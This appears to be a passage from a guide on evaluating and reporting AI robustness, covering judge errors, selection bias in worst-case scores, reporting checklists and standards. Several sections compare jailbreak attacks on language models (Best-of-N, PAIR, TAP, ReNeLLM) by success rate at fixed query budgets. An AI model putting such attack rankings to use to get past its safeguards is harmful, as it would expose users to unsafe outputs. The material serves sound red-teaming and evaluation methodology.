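In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful. That attack tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer.

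The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are real failures and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 91% chance of including at least one. But the errors may well be correlated. On some requests, four other judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a person needs to read the answers.

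Those four judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of the flagged answers. This is a harder test than ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every answer, rightly or wrongly, and most of the obvious refusals were gone. The result is good evidence that a flagged answer needs checking, but it does not mean the judges are right only half the time on all outputs.

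Judge errors can also make a model look sensitive to wording. Many benchmarks use scripts that mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't in the expected format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared the rankings of four open models under different prompts. The rank correlation was 0.31 with such scripts and 0.92 with a language model as the judge. However, *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a language-model judge can give different verdicts when it receives an identical prompt twice, so a tester should measure that variation before blaming the wording.

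### The worst of many noisy scores

With valid perturbations and a perfect judge, the worst score can still be too high because of chance. Suppose every perturbation in a set makes a system fail exactly 20% of the time. The tester runs each perturbation 50 times, on separate random inputs, and keeps the one with the most failures. A single perturbation's measured rate has a standard deviation of

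$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 100 such rates is 35% on average, even though no perturbation is worse than any other. The table shows the average result for several designs.

| Perturbations tried | Runs of each | Highest measured rate | Same perturbation, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 35% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 20% |
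| 100 | 500 | 25% | 20% |

Re-scoring removes the bias because the new runs weren't used to choose the perturbation. This is why Roy and colleagues measured each searched device again on different inputs. The tester should make the choice before re-scoring, because someone who re-scored the ten worst perturbations with 50 new runs each and reported the highest result would still get about 29% on average.

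Testing a deterministic system on a single input avoids this bias, since the same perturbation causes the same failure every time. The bias returns if the claim is about an average over many inputs, because the selected perturbation may, by chance, be more effective on the sampled inputs than on others.

Chance can also produce a failure on almost every question. If a model gets a certain maths question wrong 10% of the time, however it is worded, a search that tries 15 rewordings has a 79% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Researchers may then report that they found a wording the model can't handle.

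### Plain repeats as a control

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, checked whether the failures their search found came from invalid rewrites. The search starts from questions that a model has answered correctly. One language model rewrites the question, the tested model answers it, and a verifier checks that the meaning is the same and the answer is wrong. The search runs five of these conversations in parallel, with up to three rewrites in each, and stops at the first failure. Three people read 120 of the failures and confirmed 117 of them, so few came from invalid rewrites.

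As a control, Hou and colleagues asked the original question as many times as they had asked rewritten ones during the search. They also ran each failed rewrite five more times. The figures are percentages.

| Model and questions | Failed with plain repeats | Failed with rewriting | Correct when re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 68 | 94 | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition maths | 78 | 89 | 41 |
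| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, school maths | 39 | 62 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, competition maths | 42 | 63 | 46 |

The rewriting search produced only 11 to 26 percentage points more failures than plain repetition. Without that control, a tester might have blamed the wording for all the failures in the second column of figures.

However, the comparison is not quite even. The plain repeats used a setting that lets the model's answers vary, while the figures for rewriting match the main results, for which the model always picked the most likely next word. Repeating a question at that setting would change almost nothing, so the rewording probably did trigger most of the failures. But any harmless rewording might have done the same, so a better control would use the same number of random rewordings at the same setting.

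In the re-runs, the models answered about half of the failed rewrites correctly, so many of the failures were not stable. The failures would still show a real weakness if the models would do much better on re-runs of the original questions, but Hou and colleagues did not report the same five re-runs for those. They had selected the originals for a correct answer and the rewrites for a wrong one, so chance alone would produce some difference between the two.

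### Prompt changes that act like noise

If no kind of rewording is consistently harder than another, a ranking of them by measured damage mostly reflects chance. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They used 24 settings that combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, inserted noise such as random characters, and two levels of randomness in the models' answers. About 70% of their statistical tests found no significant effect on accuracy, and no factor explained more than about 0.5% of the variation. They conclude that the perturbations act as arbitrary noise.

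The 0.5% effect occurred on a dataset where average accuracy was 73%. At that accuracy, it corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points between versions of the prompt, which would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 94% on a set of yes-or-no questions but gave the same answer under all 24 settings on only 56% of them. On film reviews, the mistakes were concentrated on certain texts. The models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if errors were independent.

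The finding is therefore a good reason to re-score the "worst" prompt style before publishing the result, but not to stop searching for bad wordings of individual questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light changes and say their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks. Even light changes sometimes do more harm, as padding did to the smallest Llama model in *Brittlebench*.

### A worst case is not a rate

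A real, repeatable failure can still mislead a reader who takes it as a sign that failures are common. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures how far a failure extends around the perturbation that an attack has found. Let $v$ be the direction of that perturbation, scaled to length 1. The tester draws random noise that leans towards $v$,

$$\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\kappa v, I)$$

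rescales it to the size of the original perturbation, and records how often the network fails. At $\kappa = 0$ the noise has no preferred direction. As $\kappa$ grows, the draws become more like the attack itself.

For an image with $D$ values, Rossolini proposes $\kappa = D^{1/4}$ as a reference point at which the noise still behaves much like undirected noise. For ImageNet, this $\kappa$ is about 20, and a draw's typical correlation with the attack, before rescaling, is only 0.05. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 at a radius of 4/255.

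| Attack | Success rate | Failure rate at $\kappa \approx 20$ | $\kappa$ needed for 25% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| One gradient step | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Rossolini's noisy search | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

PGD with 20 steps succeeded on every image, but noise biased slightly towards its perturbations caused failures only 1.5% of the time. With the attack that had the lowest success rate, such noise caused failures about six times as often. Rossolini's search did best by this measure because it averages the gradient over noisy copies at each step, which steers it towards wide regions of failure.

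An adversarial example is evidence of risk under random perturbation if the failures persist when $\kappa$ is low. In these experiments, the images at high risk under nearly undirected noise were mostly ones that the network already classified with low confidence. Such noise usually did not cause failures on images that the network classified confidently, even when an attack could.

Direct sampling gave similar results. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as broken if any of them caused an error. The share of broken images was still well below the attacks' success rates, except at large radii. These findings apply to noise spread over all the pixels, and a network that withstands such noise may still fail often under motion blur or a change in lighting.

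### When rarity is no comfort

A low failure rate under random draws offers little protection against someone who chooses the perturbation. PGD needed only 20 steps to find failures that are very rare in random noise, and an attacker who has found one can use it as often as the system allows. Rossolini accepts this point and recommends measuring the risk under noise in addition to running the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that serve as an "existence proof" from those that measure a rate.

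There may also be no attacker and no new random draw each time a system runs. An optical processor leaves the factory with a set of misalignments that changes only slowly. If one device in 1,000 has a bad combination of misalignments, the failure rate across the factory's output is 0.1%, but the owner of that device has the larger error every day. The 0.1% rate also understates the risk if the misalignments share a cause, such as a worn mould that shifts every lens in a batch by the same amount. The factory might then produce no bad devices for years, followed by several thousand in a row.

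## What a robustness report should state

Readers often see only a one-sentence robustness claim, such as "the model is robust to noise". To judge it, they need to know what kind of evidence it is based on, because each kind supports a different claim.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits | Sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: 1,000 draws, no failures | "With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of perturbations drawn from this distribution cause a failure." | "No perturbation in the set causes a failure." |
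| Exhaustive search: all 775 grid points, no failures | "No perturbation on this grid causes a failure on the tested inputs." | "No shift or rotation in this range causes a failure." |
| Guided search: largest error found is 3% | "The worst-case error is at least 3%, and these searches found nothing larger within this budget." | "The worst-case error is 3%." |
| Certificates for 650 of 1,000 inputs | "On these 650 inputs, no perturbation in the set causes a failure." | "The system is vulnerable on the other 350 inputs." |

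A single valid failure, whatever method found it, also permits the sentence "the worst-case claim is false".

The ISO standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2, makes a similar distinction. It states that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis (ISO, 2023). It adds that most such proofs are local, so they do not extend to other inputs.

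*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) provides a good model for the third row. It sets out a plan to search for ways of cheating several rules for scoring scientists' reputations. The search must first rediscover the exploits that an earlier study found, and it gets the same budget against every rule. A rule counts as robust only if it also withstands the strategies developed against the other rules. Even then, the plan is to report each result as the best attack found with a given search budget.

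### What to report and why

ISO has also drafted a companion standard on statistical tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. The draft, ISO (2025), and the earlier guides for testers already ask for several of these items:

1. The system tested, including its version, numerical precision and active safeguards. ISO's draft recommends testing again if deployment changes the arithmetic, since that can affect robustness.
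2. The perturbation set, its size and the reason for its limits. The size tells the reader whether an exhaustive search was possible. ISO's draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations.
3. The pass mark. ISO's draft requires testers to fix it in advance, which stops them from choosing one that the system happens to meet.
4. The sampling distribution. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, gives every type of perturbation equal weight and presents its overall score as a summary of that mixture. A robot that often suffers communication delays would need different weights.
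5. The search methods, with their budgets, restarts, settings and stopping rules. Carlini and colleagues also ask how the testers chose the settings, because this shows how far they adapted the search to the system.
6. Results without perturbations, on average and in the worst case found, side by side for the same inputs. A developer may have bought robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy.
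7. Curves of failures against search budget and against perturbation size. One point on a curve can favour the wrong system.
8. For repeated attempts, success at $k$ attempts, with $k$ stated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success are often ambiguous, and that researchers often leave the calculation out of the code they release.
9. Confidence intervals, and which kinds of variation they include. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, also calls for intervals.
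10. Checks of search strength, such as the share of planted weaknesses that the search found.
11. The share of failing cases that people confirmed as valid, and the judge's error rates for each system and each attack.
12. Re-scored results for any perturbation that the tester selected because it did the most harm.
13. The number of undecided inputs, so that the reader can see both ends of the bracket.
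14. The failing cases and the detailed results, where they are safe to release. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nobody can usually repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless the researchers logged their data in fine detail.

The average and worst results in item 6 can come from the same runs. Let $s_{i,m}$ be 1 if the system succeeds on task $i$ under perturbation $m$, and 0 if it fails. For $N$ tasks and $M$ perturbations, *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines

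$$\text{average success} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_{i,m}, \qquad \text{worst-case success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_m s_{i,m}$$

If each of ten tasks fails under exactly one of 20 perturbations, average success is 95% and worst-case success is zero. A tester can calculate both figures from the same 200 results.

### Attack rankings at equal budgets

Curves of failures against budget are especially important when a report compares attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published attacks on five language models, giving each attack the same limit of 100 calls to the tested model per harmful request. Every response counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers and anything the attack generates while warming up. Each response in a batch counts separately. Testing on a request stops at the first success, and the paper reports the share of requests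 that an attack has broken within $B$ calls, for every $B$ up to 100.

The table shows this share for five of the attacks, as a percentage averaged over the five models on 100 requests. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of the request. The other four use a second language model to write or revise the prompts.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
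| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but the order below it changes. Among the eight attacks that can use the full budget, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. TAP beats Best-of-N up to ten calls, ties with it at 30 and then falls behind. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. Either attack could have appeared stronger in a paper that reported only one of these budgets. Random alteration, given 100 calls, also beat six of the seven attacks that use a second model.

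A report should state which resource its budget limits. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the ReNeLLM attack needed one call to the tested model and an average of 17 calls to its helper model, while PAIR needed 13 calls to the tested model and 7 to its helper. He et al. therefore count the two kinds of call separately. They acknowledge that neither count includes the length of the texts, the price of access or the work of writing prompt templates by hand.

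The requests were resampled 2,000 times for two of the models to check how much the results depend on which requests were used. The broad pattern held, but the intervals of some attacks overlapped. The intervals also leave out variation between reruns and disagreement between judges, so the 1.4-point gap between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 100 calls is too small to rank them.

Two tests can allow the same number of responses and still differ in other ways. In a follow-up experiment on the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the story-within-a-story attack one response per request and a rewriting attack five parallel streams of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack won by 64% to 32%. When they instead gave the story attack five responses and the rewriting attack one stream of up to five rounds, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. But cutting the rewriting attack to one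 stream also removed four of its five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the budget and, where possible, reporting results at several budgets.

### Where existing guidance disagrees

Carlini and colleagues argue that a tester should keep adding gradient steps until more make no difference, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. He and colleagues point out that companies limit how often customers can call their models and may suspend accounts that send repeated attacks. The two groups disagree mostly because they have different attackers in mind. A company's limits don't apply to someone with a copy of the weights, who can search in private for months. A report should say which attacker the tester assumed, and a developer who releases the weights should assume an attacker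 who has them.

ISO's draft is weak on adversarial testing. It covers the measurement of adversarial robustness in two sentences, which mention neither a search budget nor a check of search strength. The first method it names is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on that method alone, because many defences withstand it almost perfectly but fail against stronger searches. A developer could follow the draft and still publish a robustness figure that a stronger search would show to be wrong.

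The draft's pass rule is also too lenient for small samples because it only requires the measured failure rate to be below the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a system with no failures in 100 random draws would pass, although by the rule of three its true failure rate could be 3%. Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below the threshold would be safer.

The guides also disagree about accuracy under attack, which Carlini and colleagues correctly call an upper bound on robustness and Brown and colleagues call a lower bound.

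NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is more general. It recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, and say how far the results apply beyond the conditions they tested, but it does not prescribe a search. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) surveyed 128 people, and 81% agreed that audits should include stress tests of the model, though this does not settle how hard the tests should be.

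### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

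The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They should also take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article does not define a perturbation set, a search budget or a pass mark. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

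Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites their delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. In June 2026, ISO still listed its draft on statistical tests as under development, with voting closed. For now, a provider who wants to show an "appropriate" level of robustness has to choose and defend a test, and the list above is a reasonable starting point.

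### The cost of a full report

Even a small developer can report much of this list in a few sentences. The tester already knows the perturbation set, the distribution, the budget, the stopping rule and $k$, so leaving them out saves almost no work.

The main expenses are proofs, large numbers of repeated attempts, and people's time to check failures and judges. A tester can cut these costs more safely by using a smaller random sample of inputs than by cutting the search short. Brown and colleagues accept that evaluators must weigh the cost of perturbed datasets against what they would learn from them, but argue that early spending reduces the risk of dangerous and costly failures later. If even a small search is too expensive, the developer can publish a random test and make only the claim in the first row of the table.

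Poor reporting also makes more work for other people. Carlini and colleagues recall that when Athalye's team tested the defences from the 2018 conference, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Released code and trained models would have saved most of that work. Outside checks are already scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

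### Publishing weaknesses

The other common objection is that a detailed report helps attackers. Security researchers have long answered this with Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, but allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A weakness in a trained network usually does not meet the first condition, because removing it may require retraining.

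This is a good argument for publishing methods, budgets and failure rates, but it is less convincing for the failing cases themselves. An attacker could immediately use a prompt that reliably extracts dangerous instructions, or the position of two bits that disable a model, and might need weeks to find either independently. The tester can give such cases to the developer first, let an independent evaluator confirm them, and publish only their number and type until a fix is ready. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains the cases, to show later that they existed.

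A second reason to hold some cases back is Brown and colleagues' warning that test data stop being a fair test once the developer has seen them. A developer could train the system on the published failures and pass the same test the next year without making the system more robust in general. A tester can publish some of the cases as examples and keep the rest for re-testing.

For rotated photographs of machine parts, none of this is much of a concern, and the tester can simply publish everything.

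### "Robust to rotations", rewritten

Suppose a company sells a camera system that sorts machine parts and advertises it as "robust to rotations". A full report might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Report (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| System | Part classifier, version 3.2, with 8-bit weights, as sold |
| Inputs | 2,000 images drawn at random from one factory's camera, none of them used in training |
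| Perturbation set | Every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way that keeps the part's markings in the picture (infinitely many) |
| Pass marks, fixed in advance | 90% accuracy at a random angle, and 75% of images correct at every angle |
| Distribution | Uniform over the range, which matches angles measured on the conveyor belt |
| Accuracy without rotation | 96.0% |
| Average accuracy | 93.1% with one random angle per image (95% interval: 91.9% to 94.2%) |
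| Searches | A grid of 121 angles on every image, then a local search from the three angles with the lowest margins, with up to 120 evaluations per image; stop at the first failure |
| Correct at every angle tried | 86.2% after ten random angles, 79.0% after the grid, 77.6% after 60 steps of local search, 77.6% after 120 |
| Search check | Found a planted failure 0.3 degrees wide on 97 of 100 images; random angles with the same budget found it on 70 |
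| Repeated attempts | Not applicable, since the same image always gets the same label |
| Validity | Two people viewed all 368 images that a rotation broke. In six, the markings were out of view; a new search found a valid failure for each |
| Judge | Automatic comparison with human labels; a second person disagreed with 3 of 500 labels |
| Re-scoring | The single worst angle gave 84.1% accuracy on the images used to choose it and 85.0% on 2,000 new ones |
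| Proof | 71.0% of images certified and 6.6% undecided, with a limit of ten minutes per image |
| Failing cases | All 368 images and angles, free to download |

The company could then replace its slogan with this: "At a random angle within 30 degrees, the system identifies 93% of parts correctly. For 71% of our test images, we have proved that no angle in that range causes an error. For 22%, we know of an angle that does, and for the other 7%, we don't know whether there is one."

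The system meets the first pass mark, because the lower end of the interval is above 90%. It may or may not meet the second, because 75% lies between the 71.0% that the verifier certified and the 77.6% that survived the search. For new images from the same camera, sampling error widens that range to about 69–79%.

At 1,000 evaluations a second, the searches would take about seven minutes. The verifier would take 22 hours on the 132 undecided images alone. The system would meet the second mark on the test images if a longer run certified 80 of those 132, and would miss it if the run found failures on 53.
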